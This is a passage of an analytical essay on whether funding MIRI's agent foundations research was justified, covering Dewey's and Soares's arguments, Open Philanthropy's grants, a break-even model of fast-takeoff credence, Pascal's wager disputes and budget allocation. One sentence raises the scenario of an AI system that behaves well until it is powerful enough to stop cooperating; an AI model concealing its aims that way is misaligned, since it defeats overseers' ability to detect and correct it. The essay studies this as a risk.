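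In both of his main estimates, Dewey assumed that HRAD had already reached a high level of maturity. If researchers did relatively little other alignment work, he thought there was about a 20 per cent chance that mature HRAD would significantly help them build aligned AI around the time any advanced AI became possible. His estimate fell to about 10 per cent when he took other alignment research into account, and he thought decisions should depend on that lower figure. In effect, he expected other work to make HRAD unnecessary in about half of the cases where it would otherwise have helped. The probability that MIRI's agenda would succeed also depended on whether the theory would mature in time, which Dewey did not estimate.

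Dewey mainly doubted that the work could be applied. HRAD researchers wanted complete descriptions of good reasoning, built from principles chosen because they are desirable in themselves. Dewey knew of no case in which anyone had used such a description to fix or prevent a problem in a real AI system. The closest example was AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought that was a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for. A usable approximation of an ideal theory might also lose the properties that made the theory attractive. For example, someone could in principle describe a neural network that predicts its next input as a rough version of Solomonoff's ideal predictor, but the description might not explain how the network works or why it fails.

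Soares replied that AIXI had little influence partly because it combined ideas that researchers were already using. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes provided better examples. Engineers use Bayesian probability to justify and understand modern machine learning methods, even when they do not calculate exact probabilities, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. Being useful in this way is a lower standard than completely describing an AI system, which makes it more plausible that HRAD would help somebody, but it gives less support to the claim that AI would probably be disastrous without HRAD.

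Dewey also noticed that HRAD had few strong supporters among AI researchers. He accepted that MIRI's position outside academia and its unusual way of writing could explain some of this, and he thought its decision theory was a very significant advance in philosophy that most philosophers had overlooked. But academic researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had promoted, such as correctable AI, so he doubted that social barriers were the main reason they ignored HRAD. Soares had answered a version of this objection in 2016, writing that MIRI deliberately looked for questions that did not suit established fields, hoping that some were important and fairly easy but had been missed because they required unfamiliar methods. One would expect experts to show little interest if that were true, but also if the questions were unimportant.

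Dewey was most impressed by the alternative of training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, an idea he took largely from Christiano. A harmful decision would then have to come from a series of steps that people endorsed. The system could imitate human judgement imperfectly and still be safe, since even a rough understanding of people would include the fact that they do not want to be killed or manipulated. Researchers could also train it to check with people when a situation was unfamiliar or a mistake could do serious harm. Dewey was roughly 75 per cent confident that other research of this sort was more promising than HRAD, though he called his arguments loose and noted that people had done very little work on the idea.

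Soares did not discuss this proposal in detail in his reply. He argued that a way to ensure a system was working on the right problems in the intended way would be particularly hard to improvise late in development. Designers without a theory of how a system should pursue goals in a realistic environment would have to rely more on guesswork and trial and error.

This raised the question of how much people could learn from trial and error. Dewey thought that if a lack of theory left many dangerous gaps, some would probably cause failures in earlier systems, and researchers who cared about alignment could then recognise that they needed something like HRAD. He admitted that some failures would give no such warning, as when a system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop cooperating. Soares agreed that many failures would be visible. He expected that a serious flaw would most often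 produce a system that did not work, and otherwise quite possibly one that was obviously misaligned. But he thought that a careful team might see the problem clearly and still be unable to solve it in a reasonable time. He compared the mistakes that worried him to a small early-1970s choice about how the C programming language stores text, which was still causing security flaws decades later.

As with Karnofsky's proposal to wait, the answer depends largely on takeoff speed, because a warning is of little use if there aren't years left to act on it. Dewey's argument is therefore a good reason to keep some people working on HRAD, so that there is something to build on, but a weaker reason to make it the field's main focus before any failures suggest that it is needed.

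Dewey reached much the same conclusion. He thought HRAD attracted fewer new researchers to AI safety than other work did, but he also thought few other funders would support it, so a donor's money could make more difference there. He wanted enough HRAD research to gather evidence about whether it applied to advanced AI, and to let other researchers encounter it and perhaps become advocates. He judged that MIRI was already about the right size for this and was ambivalent about funding its growth. Soares did not address MIRI's size in his reply, but MIRI planned at the time to roughly double its budget.

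### The 2017 grant

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, a much earlier and larger grant than it had expected to make. The main reason was a very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and considered outstanding by others in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone as qualified who was so enthusiastic about MIRI's work. It had also made more grants in the field by then and was less worried that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

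Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, on balance, because of its technical advisors' opinions, but it now saw a much more robust case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One enthusiastic expert can reasonably make a long shot look better even if the average opinion stays low, because a long shot needs only a small chance of a very large benefit. The evidence was still thin, though, since Open Philanthropy had been looking for a reviewer like this, and the longer anyone looks, the more likely they are to find one. The reviewer's praise for logical induction also doesn't address the advisors' concern from 2016 that results of this kind would not help with deep learning.

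Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million a year was half of a conservative estimate of what MIRI could usefully spend from 2018 to 2020, and the grant depended on other donors providing the rest, according to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*. Open Philanthropy usually avoided paying more than half of an organisation's budget so that the organisation would not depend too heavily on one funder.

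The grant also settled a bet that Lewis had made after the 2016 review with Carl Shulman, the former MIRI researcher. They had wagered $1,000 at even odds on whether Open Philanthropy's next review would judge MIRI's research more favourably, with the loser donating the money to a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman won and chose MIRI, and Lewis accepted that MIRI was doing better than he had supposed. The bet was a better test of MIRI's defenders than most of their arguments, because both sides had committed themselves before the result. But it was about how Open Philanthropy's opinion would change, and that opinion could improve considerably and still be sceptical.

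### The later grants

Open Philanthropy made two more grants while its 2017 grant was still running. It increased the 2019 grant that November, and the table includes the increase.

| Award | Amount | Period | Main reason for the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | One year | Substantial value in MIRI, but strong reservations about its research |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | Three years | Positive review of logical induction; less concern about signalling endorsement |
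| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | Two years | Combined judgements of a committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | Two years | Combined judgements of the same committee |

The four grants come to about $14.6 million. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) that its view of the pros and cons was similar to before, and that its Committee for Effective Altruism Support had set the amount of the 2019 grant. It gave almost the same explanation for the 2020 grant. These two grants are therefore poor evidence that its staff had come to think more highly of agent foundations.

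The 2020 grant was MIRI's largest to date. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2020) lists that foundation's share as $6,243,750. The remaining $1.46 million came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. MIRI (2020) expected the grant and the money still due from 2019 to provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60 per cent of its predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021. About 10 of those percentage points came from Delo's money, so the rest stayed close to the usual limit of half the budget.

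By then MIRI was working mainly on its 2017 directions. Open Philanthropy also gave it a separate $150,000 for a retraining programme. Shlegeris described this in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA* as grants for people to study machine learning for three months, to make it easier for them to move into AI safety. The later money supported several projects, and only part of it can count as a bet on the mathematics that the reviewers had assessed in 2016.

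## What credences would have justified the bet?

When Open Philanthropy made its larger grant in 2017, it thought MIRI's research had some chance of being extremely valuable. A small chance can be worth paying for, but only if the same money and people would do less good elsewhere. That comparison depends on the probability of a fast takeoff and on several other beliefs that are easier to overlook.

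The Global Priorities Project, a research group with ties to Oxford, proposed a model of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work as a whole. It expected the best kind of work to depend on when human-level AI arrives, what design produces it, and whether something better quickly supersedes it. Direct safety work would be preferable if AI came soon, while theory would be more important if it came much later. A much smaller model is enough to compare agent foundations with a single alternative. Its numbers are illustrative rather than measured, and readers can substitute their own.

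### A break-even model

Suppose a donor can pay either for agent foundations or, at the same cost, for experiments on existing AI systems. Theory pays off only if three things happen:

- Timelines are long, so that there is time for theory. Call this probability L.
- The theory reaches maturity in that time. The model puts this at 0.2.
- The mature theory applies to the AI that people actually build. The model puts this at 0.25.

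If all three happen, the benefit still depends on takeoff. Count it as 1 in a fast takeoff, when people have little else to rely on, and as 0.3 in a slow one, when they could learn some of the same lessons from weaker systems. Let F be the donor's credence in a fast takeoff, and assume that it is the same whether timelines are long or short. The value of theory is then

L × 0.2 × 0.25 × [F × 1 + (1 − F) × 0.3] = L × (0.015 + 0.035F).

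On the same scale, let the experiments be worth 0.02 in a slow takeoff and 0.005 in a fast one, when their lessons are less likely to carry over. Their value is

0.02 × (1 − F) + 0.005 × F = 0.02 − 0.015F.

Theory becomes more attractive as F rises and the experiments become less so. The two are equally good when

L × (0.015 + 0.035F) = 0.02 − 0.015F,

which gives

F = (0.02 − 0.015L) / (0.015 + 0.035L).

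This is the break-even credence in a fast takeoff. A donor with a higher credence should choose theory, and one with a lower credence should choose the experiments. If L is 0.6, the break-even credence is 0.011 / 0.036, or about 31 per cent.

| Probability of long timelines (L) | Break-even credence in a fast takeoff |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.6 | 31% |
| 0.3 | 61% |
| 0.15 | 88% |

Someone confident of long timelines can choose theory even if they think a fast takeoff is quite unlikely, but someone who expects AI soon has to be nearly certain that takeoff will be fast. If L is below 0.1, even complete certainty of a fast takeoff doesn't justify choosing theory, because theory is then worth less than 0.005 in a fast takeoff, and the experiments are worth more than that.

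Doubts about the research have the same effect as doubts about timelines. The model multiplies the three probabilities, so halving any of them halves the value of theory. If L stays at 0.6 but the probability of maturity falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the break-even credence rises from 31 to 61 per cent, as it does when L falls to 0.3. A donor could therefore give Yudkowsky's view of takeoff a 50 per cent credence and still reject agent foundations because they doubt that a dozen mathematicians would finish in time.

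### Which assumptions matter most?

A defender of MIRI might say that experiments on weak systems are worth nothing in a fast takeoff. A critic might accept the original figures for the experiments but give a mature theory only a 5 per cent chance of applying.

| Probability of long timelines (L) | Defender's break-even credence | Critic's break-even credence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13% | 81% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 95% |
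| 0.3 | 51% | None: experiments always win |
| 0.15 | 70% | None: experiments always win |

The defender's change helps little unless timelines are short, because the original figures already made the experiments nearly worthless in a fast takeoff. The critic's change does far more damage, because it cuts the value of theory to a fifth in every case. Dewey's estimates of the chance that mature HRAD would help, 20 per cent or 10 per cent depending on how much other research people do, are between the two. With L at 0.6, they give break-even credences of about 40 and 70 per cent respectively.

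A defender would do better to argue about slow takeoffs. If experiments are worth 0.01 in a slow takeoff instead of 0.02, and L is 0.6, the break-even credence falls from 31 per cent to 4 per cent. If experiments are worth 0.04, it rises to 55 per cent. In 2014 hardly anyone was doing safety experiments on machine-learning systems, so there was little evidence for any of these figures. A person who thought such work would teach researchers nothing about more capable systems could have chosen theory while giving almost no credence to a fast takeoff. The break-even credence also depends on the importance of theory in a slow takeoff. Lowering that from 0.3 to 0.1 raises the credence to 40 per cent, and raising it to 0.6 lowers the credence to 7 per cent.

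This helps explain why people who agreed about takeoff could still disagree about MIRI. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky, for example, disagreed about both how useful experiments would be and how much time was left to do them.

### The same bet in 2014 and 2017

Here, long timelines means arrival after 2035. The range suggested earlier for a careful person in 2014 was a 15 to 40 per cent chance of arrival before then. That makes L between 0.6 and 0.85, and the break-even credence in a fast takeoff between 16 and 31 per cent. Reasonable credences in a fast takeoff ranged from 10 to 60 per cent. A donor at the midpoint, 35 per cent, would have chosen theory. A donor who relied on the surveys' median of about 10 per cent would not have, even if certain of long timelines.

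By 2017, L had fallen and deep learning looked more likely to last. Suppose that a mature theory has a 10 per cent chance of applying to AI built by deep learning and a 30 per cent chance of applying to anything else. Suppose also that, if timelines are long, the probability of deep learning is about a quarter in 2014 and about a half in 2017. The middle of the earlier ranges implies roughly this, if an early AI would use deep learning nine times in ten. Applicability is then

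0.25 × 0.10 + 0.75 × 0.30 = 0.25 in 2014, and

0.50 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.20 in 2017.

At the midpoints of the timeline ranges, L falls from 0.725 to 0.65. Together the two changes raise the break-even credence from 23 per cent to 37 per cent, while the donor's credence in a fast takeoff stays at 35 per cent. The bet goes from fairly comfortable to roughly even without any new evidence about takeoff. Because the inputs are invented, the difference between 35 and 37 is far too small to settle anything. The rise from 23 to 37 is more informative, because it follows from changes in belief that MIRI's staff partly shared.

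### What did MIRI's leaders say about their odds?

Yudkowsky had argued in several places that MIRI had a "medium" probability of success. In *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?*, Peter Hurford (2013), who was comparing MIRI with other ways to do good, asked where this estimate came from and what would count as success. Yudkowsky answered that success most obviously meant building a Friendly AI, though he would not feel that MIRI had let down its donors if it closed and others reused its work. His estimate depended mostly on the fact that nobody else seemed to be doing the work, so one more person would make more difference than in a crowded field. He also asked why, if the problem were ordinary mathematics of no great importance, anyone would doubt that paying for workshops and researchers would lead to progress.

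A commenter, Furcas, replied that progress was not the same as success. MIRI was racing people who were working on an easier problem, and getting 80 per cent of the way would be no help if those people finished first. That was a good answer. A neglected problem may well have easy results left to find, which is a reason to raise the estimate of maturity a little, but neglect has no bearing on when AI will arrive or whether a finished theory will apply to it.

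Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought that MIRI's existence had reduced the risk of human extinction, but by less than 10 percentage points. He gave many reasons for the lower figure. AI might be too far off for MIRI to be very relevant, MIRI's approach might be wrong, other people might do the same work later, and some of its results might speed up AI. He also expected most of the AI community to mobilise as the technology came closer, and to do in a fraction of the time what a small group could do in decades. He did not conclude that MIRI was a poor use of money. He pointed out that most laboratories working on a malaria vaccine will not invent one, and that a 10 per cent chance of averting human extinction would be worth trillions of dollars, so a charity of MIRI's size could be worth funding at far lower odds.

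But Shulman thought that MIRI owed its donors an estimate, because they had other things to spend money on. The estimate would have to cover timelines, takeoff, the usefulness of MIRI's research and the quality of the alternatives, which are the main inputs to the model above. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that donors could compare the relative plausibility of plans without putting a number on any of them. He wrote "I honestly haven't a clue" about how to estimate such probabilities. He preferred to ask whether there was a better way to attack the hardest part of the problem, or a plan that did not need someone else to perform a miracle.

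Yudkowsky was right that absolute numbers are unnecessary. If theory and experiments were both a tenth as valuable as the model assumes, every break-even credence would stay the same, because only the ratio of their values matters. But his test implicitly assigns a value to the alternatives, because saying that another plan relies on a miracle means valuing it at about zero. If experiments are worth nothing in any takeoff, theory is the better bet whatever the donor believes. Shulman, Karnofsky and others disputed that the alternatives were worth nothing.

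Shulman had the impression that Yudkowsky avoided estimates partly to protect his motivation. Yudkowsky strongly denied that he would ever hold a belief he knew to be false, and asked Anna Salamon, who had been present at the conversations, what she remembered. In an email that she pasted into the 2013 thread at his request, she confirmed that he had never endorsed holding false beliefs. She did recall him saying several times, though she could not reproduce his exact words, that it would be hard to do focused research while estimating a 1 per cent chance of success. He had also avoided giving probabilities in many contexts. Yudkowsky replied that he found the question annoying because discussing it did nothing to solve the problem and any honest answer would make him look arrogant. Someone answered that the discussion was useful to people who had to choose between ways of reducing the risk.

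A researcher can work well without estimating the chance of success, and may even work better that way. But a donor deciding between two programmes needs at least a rough comparison of them, and Yudkowsky's motivation was no substitute for one.

Shulman offered ways to test MIRI's confidence. He would stop complaining if a small MIRI team produced two advances as important to AI as Judea Pearl's work on causal networks. He was also willing to predict how a jury of AI experts, judging blind, would rate the output of MIRI's workshops against that of comparably qualified researchers. Yudkowsky thought academic opinion was a terrible test of ideas without overwhelming evidence, and he did not particularly expect to pass it before the end of the world. His reasons were defensible, but his answer gave donors in 2013 no specific credence and no agreed way to check whether MIRI was overconfident.

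Soares gave more detail in 2016, when he guessed that humanity had a fairly low probability of success, with wide error bars. He said MIRI's own odds of ensuring that the first general AI designs would be easy to align were not "stellar", but he was comfortable putting them above 1 per cent. As he understood it, the word "medium" came from an older argument about tiny probabilities, in which anything like 1 or 10 per cent counted as medium. Few of the donors who read the word in 2013 would have guessed that it could mean 1 per cent. In the model, with L at 0.6, theory has a 3 per cent chance of being ready in time and applicable, which is compatible with what Soares said.

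### Small chances of very large gains

Yudkowsky insisted on "medium" because he did not want people to support MIRI for the wrong reason. Pascal's wager is the argument that a person should believe in God because belief takes only a few tedious hours and the possible reward is infinite, so even a small chance that God exists is enough. A familiar objection, which *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* repeats, is that many religions promise the same reward, so its size is no reason to choose one over another. The same objection applies to choosing among rival programmes to prevent human extinction.

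Yudkowsky rejected this kind of reasoning altogether. In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013), he wrote that anyone who plans their life around a 1 in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. He also thought people should not need to, because with so many powerful technologies on the way, someone who finds only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world in one place should be able to find a larger one elsewhere. When a reader asked whether 10 per cent was also too small, Yudkowsky answered that he would usually ignore a one-time chance of 0.1 per cent, but that 10 per cent was much too high to ignore in a major strategic decision, though he would still be uncomfortable building his life around it.

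Yudkowsky's main example was a 1939 conversation about nuclear chain reactions. Leo Szilard had seen that they might be possible, and Enrico Fermi called this a remote possibility. When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Yudkowsky thought Fermi's real mistake was estimating only ten per cent, so he did not treat the story as a lesson in multiplying a small probability by a large stake. The known physics suggested chain reactions, and Yudkowsky saw no physical reason to think them unlikely. He suspected that Fermi was playing the part of the cautious senior scientist, and would have said one per cent, or one in ten thousand, if he had known what Rabi would reply.

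The example is a fair warning against sceptics who invent low numbers. It is less helpful for estimating MIRI's odds, because Szilard had a physical argument that other physicists could check, and it concerned whether a danger was real. Nobody had a comparable argument that a theory of ideal reasoning would be finished in time and would apply to real AI. A donor could accept everything Yudkowsky wrote about Fermi, conclude that the danger from AI was large, and still think MIRI had a very small chance of preventing it.

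Yudkowsky addressed that combination in *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, a reply to someone who had compared the case for MIRI to Pascal's. The critic had mentioned odds of 1 in 2,000. Before looking at the talk in question, Yudkowsky promised to disown its argument if it gave no higher probability than that of saving the world. The talk's estimate was a chain of four probabilities: 80 per cent that people eventually build AI, 80 per cent that AI without safeguards kills everyone, 40 per cent that people manage to create safeguards, and 30 per cent that current work is the reason they manage it. The product is

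0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.077,

which the talk gave as 7 per cent. Yudkowsky did not fully agree with the inputs, but he thought that sane people act on a 7 per cent chance of a large payoff all the time, for instance when they start an internet company.

He also distinguished the chance that a whole programme succeeds from the chance that a single donation makes the difference. If $30 million buys a 3 per cent chance of success, each dollar buys a one-in-a-billion chance. That is no more Pascalian than voting in a large election or giving $10 to cancer research, since any large effort that either succeeds or fails divides up this way. In his view, the argument becomes Pascal's wager only when someone gives the whole route to safety a tiny probability and then uses the size of the stakes to end the discussion.

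The critic's best reply was that, for a donor, the 30 per cent has to be the probability that humanity survives with MIRI and would not have survived without it. Yudkowsky had defended the number as the probability that MIRI would have something to do with the eventual solution, which is a weaker condition. If the stricter probability is 3 per cent, the product falls to about 0.8 per cent. This is one of Shulman's objections in another form, and it is correct, but 0.8 per cent is still sixteen times 1 in 2,000.

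A chance of success well below 1 per cent need not rule a project out. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues against people who put a risk at only 1 in 1,000 and conclude that working on it would mean falling for Pascal's wager. A probability that is ten times lower makes a project ten times less promising, other things being equal, but the project still deserves consideration. The essay suggests that something like 1 in 10 billion would be a reasonable point to start worrying about Pascal's wager. By that standard, neither MIRI's defenders nor most of its critics ever gave it Pascalian odds. The complaint that MIRI was asking donors to gamble on a vanishingly small probability was therefore mostly mistaken. A complaint that donors had better bets available would have been much harder to answer.

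### What the model leaves out

The model treats its inputs as independent, and some of them probably aren't. *Back of the envelope calculations around the singularity*, an early online attempt at this kind of sum, began with two kinds of world. It gave a 20 per cent chance to one in which intelligence is a simple quantity, like the number of neutrons in a reactor, and AI develops fast. It gave 60 per cent to one in which intelligence depends on its surroundings, like fitness in biology, and AI develops slowly and messily. If that is right, a fast takeoff and a usable theory tend to occur together. Suppose applicability is 0.4 in a fast takeoff and 0.1 in a slow one. Average applicability is still 0.25 for a donor who thinks the two equally likely, but with L at 0.6 the value of theory rises from 0.0195 to 0.0258, because the theory is now more likely to apply in a fast takeoff, when it is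 most needed.

A connection between takeoff and timelines could instead weaken the case for theory. For a donor who gives a fast takeoff 40 per cent and long timelines 60 per cent, theory is worth 0.0174 and the experiments 0.014 if the two are independent. But perhaps a fast takeoff is most likely when AI arrives unexpectedly early. If the probability of long timelines is 0.3 in a fast takeoff and 0.8 in a slow one, the overall probability is still 0.6, but the value of theory drops to 0.0132, below that of the experiments. An early arrival would also leave fewer years for anyone to work on safety, so each extra researcher on methods that could be ready soon might do more good than in the model.

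The model also leaves out a donor's chance to learn something and change course. Suppose that applicability is either 0.45 or 0.05, with equal probability, and that a cheap trial would reveal which. Without the trial, a donor with L at 0.6 and only a 20 per cent credence in a fast takeoff would choose experiments, worth 0.017 to them, over theory, worth 0.0132. With the trial, they can continue with theory if applicability is high, when it is worth about 0.024, and switch to experiments if it is low. This gives them about 0.020 on average, a fifth more than choosing experiments at the start. Such a donor had a good reason to pay for a little agent foundations research in 2013 despite expecting a slow takeoff. The gain disappears if the trial gives no clear answer, or if the people running it would continue with theory whatever the result.

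Muehlhauser's reasons for the 2013 strategy, attracting able people and learning from the attempt, were partly of this kind. In the thread he added that some people drawn in by the mathematics had already turned to strategy, while others had lost interest because they had no technical problem to work on. A commenter called it a warning sign to find new reasons for a decision already made. Muehlhauser accepted the point but said these reasons were close to the ones that had originally changed his mind. If such benefits add 0.005 to the value of theory, the break-even credence at L = 0.6 falls from 31 to 17 per cent. But experiments train people too, so only the extra benefit from theory should count.

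A harm of the same size would raise the break-even credence to 44 per cent. Wei Dai pointed out that a low chance of success justifies work only if the work has no serious negative consequences. He worried that the work could speed up AI, and that a team close to building a safe system might accidentally build an unsafe one or have its results stolen. He preferred research on subjects such as ethics and consciousness, which seemed unlikely to speed anything up. Yudkowsky was unconvinced that the expected effect was negative, and thought MIRI should mostly keep private any results that shortened timelines. Dai replied that "every AGI researcher is unconvinced by that, about their own work". Yudkowsky's confidence was therefore weak evidence, but Dai's reply doesn't establish how large the harm would be.

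It is also reasonable to distrust the whole exercise. Yudkowsky found the talk's two figures of 80 per cent suspicious because they were so moderate, as numbers tend to be when someone is unconsciously trying to sound reasonable. The same could be said of 0.2 and 0.25. He also warned that people can make almost anything look improbable if they list every step that has to go right and leave out the other ways in which it could succeed. This is a serious objection to the model, in which theory has to pass three tests while the experiments simply receive a value. Suppose there are two further ways for agent foundations to help, such as an unexpected use for a partial result, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance. With L at 0.6, the chance that at least one route succeeds is

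1 − 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.068,

more than double the original 3 per cent. With the same weights for importance, theory then beats the experiments even if a fast takeoff is impossible. But experiments can have unexpected uses as well. If they also get two extra routes, each worth a 2 per cent chance in a slow takeoff, the break-even credence returns to about 38 per cent.

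## How much of the field's money and people should it have taken?

The break-even model compares two programmes for a single donor, who gives everything to the better one. A whole field can't sensibly divide its resources that way, because the hundredth researcher on a programme usually adds much less than the first. Beyond some point, the next person would do more good elsewhere, even on a programme that looks worse overall.

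### One organisation and a whole field

An organisation can reasonably put all its effort into one approach if other organisations are trying different ones, because the field as a whole still covers several. Specialists share a vocabulary, check one another's proofs, and don't have to keep up with several literatures. MIRI's concentration on agent foundations was therefore not a mistake in itself.

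This defence works only if the other groups exist, and in 2014 they barely did. Sebastian Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (AI Impacts, 2017) counts $1.75 million in 2014 budgets for organisations that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. MIRI spent about half of that, and the Future of Humanity Institute, which mainly studied strategy and did little technical research, spent the rest. So when MIRI's leaders chose an agenda for their handful of staff, they were in effect choosing it for most of the technical field.

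By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes. MIRI still had the largest technical group at the end of that year, with seven research fellows. Farquhar thought DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, and put OpenAI and Google Brain at 0.5 to 1.5. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, was also funding smaller academic projects. MIRI's concentration on agent foundations was therefore easier to defend in 2017 than in 2014, even though the success of deep learning had weakened the case for the agenda itself.

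### Dividing a budget

To divide a budget among programmes, a funder needs to know how quickly returns diminish. Cotton-Barratt gave a reason to expect returns to grow with the logarithm of effort. He imagined a field of many separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude and is unrelated to their benefit. Suppose about as many problems take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000. Solving everything in the harder group takes ten times as much work but does about as much good. Each doubling of effort therefore brings roughly the same benefit. He had argued earlier that the expected benefit of work on a single problem of unknown difficulty often grows in the same way.

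Suppose, then, that a programme with a budget of x produces a benefit of w × ln(x), where the weight w reflects how promising the programme is. The field wants to divide a total budget B so that the sum of w × ln(x) over all programmes is as large as possible. At the best division, the next dollar must do equal good everywhere, because otherwise the field could gain by moving a dollar. The next dollar in a programme adds w / x, so w / x must be the same for all of them, which gives

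x = B × w / (sum of all the weights).

Each programme gets a share of the budget proportional to its weight. For example, if theory has a weight of 0.10 and experiments on existing systems have a weight of 0.40, theory's share is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.40), or 20 per cent. With a budget of $10 million, theory gets $2 million and experiments get $8 million, and an extra million adds about 0.05 to either.

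A funder who thinks theory is only a quarter as promising should therefore still want the field to spend a fifth of its money on theory. The field loses little by getting the share somewhat wrong, but much more by almost abandoning a programme. The next table uses the same weights to show how much of its budget the field would in effect waste at various shares.

| Theory's share of the budget | Equivalent loss |
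|---|---|
| 1% | 35% |
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 20% | None |
| 50% | 18% |

A small donor should give everything to the area where the next dollar does more good, rather than copy these proportions. If theory has only 5 per cent of the $10 million, the next dollar does almost five times as much good there as in experiments, so a donor with $1,000 should give it all to theory. If theory already has half, the next dollar does only a quarter as much good there as in experiments, so the donor should give it all to experiments. Two donors with the same beliefs could make opposite choices a few years apart because other people's spending had changed.

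Cotton-Barratt warned that the logarithmic rule is a poor guide near the beginning or end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than the rest. In 2014 agent foundations was just beginning, and MIRI hoped to find a simple core of good reasoning that would matter more than anything else. The rule therefore describes returns in AI safety as a whole better than returns within MIRI's programme.

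### When a small share buys nothing

Real programmes have fixed costs, but the rule, taken literally, gives at least a small sum to every idea with any promise. An essay for the Global Priorities Project describes a task with one part of completely unknown difficulty and another that predictably takes 1,000 units of work. Nobody can finish it with fewer than 1,000 units, and the chance of finishing may be concentrated just above that point, so returns are not even roughly logarithmic.

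Suppose that theory achieves nothing on less than $1 million a year, because a smaller team could not do the work. With the same weights of 0.10 for theory and 0.40 for experiments, and budgets in units of $100,000, spending $1 million on theory is worth 0.10 × ln(10), or about 0.23. If the field has $1.75 million in total, as in 2014, taking that million from experiments reduces their value by 0.40 × ln(1.75 / 0.75), or about 0.34, so the field should spend nothing on theory. If it has $3 million, the reduction is only 0.40 × ln(3 / 2), or about 0.16, and the field should pay for the team.

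The right share for theory jumps from zero to 44 per cent when the field's budget passes about $2.3 million. It then falls as the field grows, until it levels off at 20 per cent at $5 million. A funder who thinks theory should get a fifth of a large field's budget could therefore defend giving it nearly half of a small one's, or nothing, depending on the cost of the minimum team. If that team cost $500,000, theory would have been worth funding even on the 2014 budget, at 29 per cent of the total. This lower minimum is probably closer to the truth, because MIRI was working with three researchers in 2015.

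These fixed costs also complicate Yudkowsky's point that one more person makes more difference in a neglected area. *Concave and convex altruism* explains that the preference for neglected causes depends on diminishing returns and can mislead when returns are increasing. For example, one person working alone on a problem that needs five may achieve nothing.

Work that takes many years causes a similar problem. If a theory needs 200 researcher-years, ten people can finish it in 20 years and five in 40. If AI arrives after 30 years, halving the team from ten to five loses all the benefit except whatever people can get from an unfinished theory. Such a programme needs steady support, and funders who set its share each year by its latest results could easily waste all the money they give it. Stopping conditions are also hard to set when most of the benefit comes at the end.

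### Backing several approaches at once

In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) studied a similar problem, which was when the US Air Force should pay for competing weapons projects with the same aim. The case for doing so was clearest when it wanted a large technical advance, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the finished system. All three conditions applied to AI safety in 2014. Agent foundations fit another of Nelson's conditions less well, that the early stages of work should greatly reduce the uncertainty. Testing an aircraft prototype shows how well it flies, but after three years of agent foundations, qualified people still disagreed about whether the results were progress.

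An approach can be worth funding even if it will probably fail. Suppose a solution is worth 100, each approach costs 2, and the approaches succeed or fail independently. An additional approach matters only if all the others fail. The field should back five approaches if each has a 50 per cent chance of success, and sixteen if each has a 10 per cent chance, because the others are then much more likely to all fail. If each has less than a 2 per cent chance, it should back none. A critic who thought MIRI's agenda would probably fail therefore also had to ask whether any other approach was much more likely to succeed.

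*Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) studies the related question of what order to search in. A searcher faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown prize and a fee for opening it, and will keep only the best prize found. Weitzman proved that the searcher should give each box a reservation price, which is the value of a prize already in hand that would make opening the box just worth the fee. As Doval states the rule, the searcher opens the boxes from the highest reservation price to the lowest and stops when the best prize so far is worth more than the reservation price of every closed box.

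For example, suppose theory costs 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of a prize worth 100. Its reservation price z satisfies 0.1 × (100 − z) = 2, so z is 80. Suppose experiments cost 1 and have an 80 per cent chance of a prize worth 20, which gives a reservation price of 18.75. The average prize is 10 for theory and 16 for experiments, but the searcher should open theory first because its reservation price is higher. *Recent Developments in Pandora’s Box Problem* (2023) recounts Weitzman's own example, in which one box has a higher average prize, a lower cost and less risk, but the searcher should still open the other first.

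This is a respectable argument for trying an unfashionable programme early, but the example shows its limits. Opening theory first is worth 21.5 on average, compared with 21.4 for opening experiments first and then theory, and 15 for opening only experiments. Almost all the benefit therefore comes from trying both rather than from the order. Weitzman's searcher also learns what is in a box as soon as he opens it, and can always go back for an earlier prize, whereas it may take decades to learn what a theory is worth. As Doval points out, the searcher must also look inside a box before taking it. AI companies can adopt a safety method that nobody has finished checking.

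Philosophers of science have asked how researchers divide themselves among methods when nobody assigns them. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that a community does better if some members work on the less promising method, and that a desire for credit can lead them to do so. Suppose ten researchers on the better method together have a 50 per cent chance of success and share the credit equally, so each expects 5 per cent of the credit. A researcher who moves alone to a worse method with a 6 per cent chance of success expects more. If the remaining nine still have a 49 per cent chance, the community's chance of at least one success rises from 50 to about 52 per cent. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first helps to divide researchers usefully among methods.

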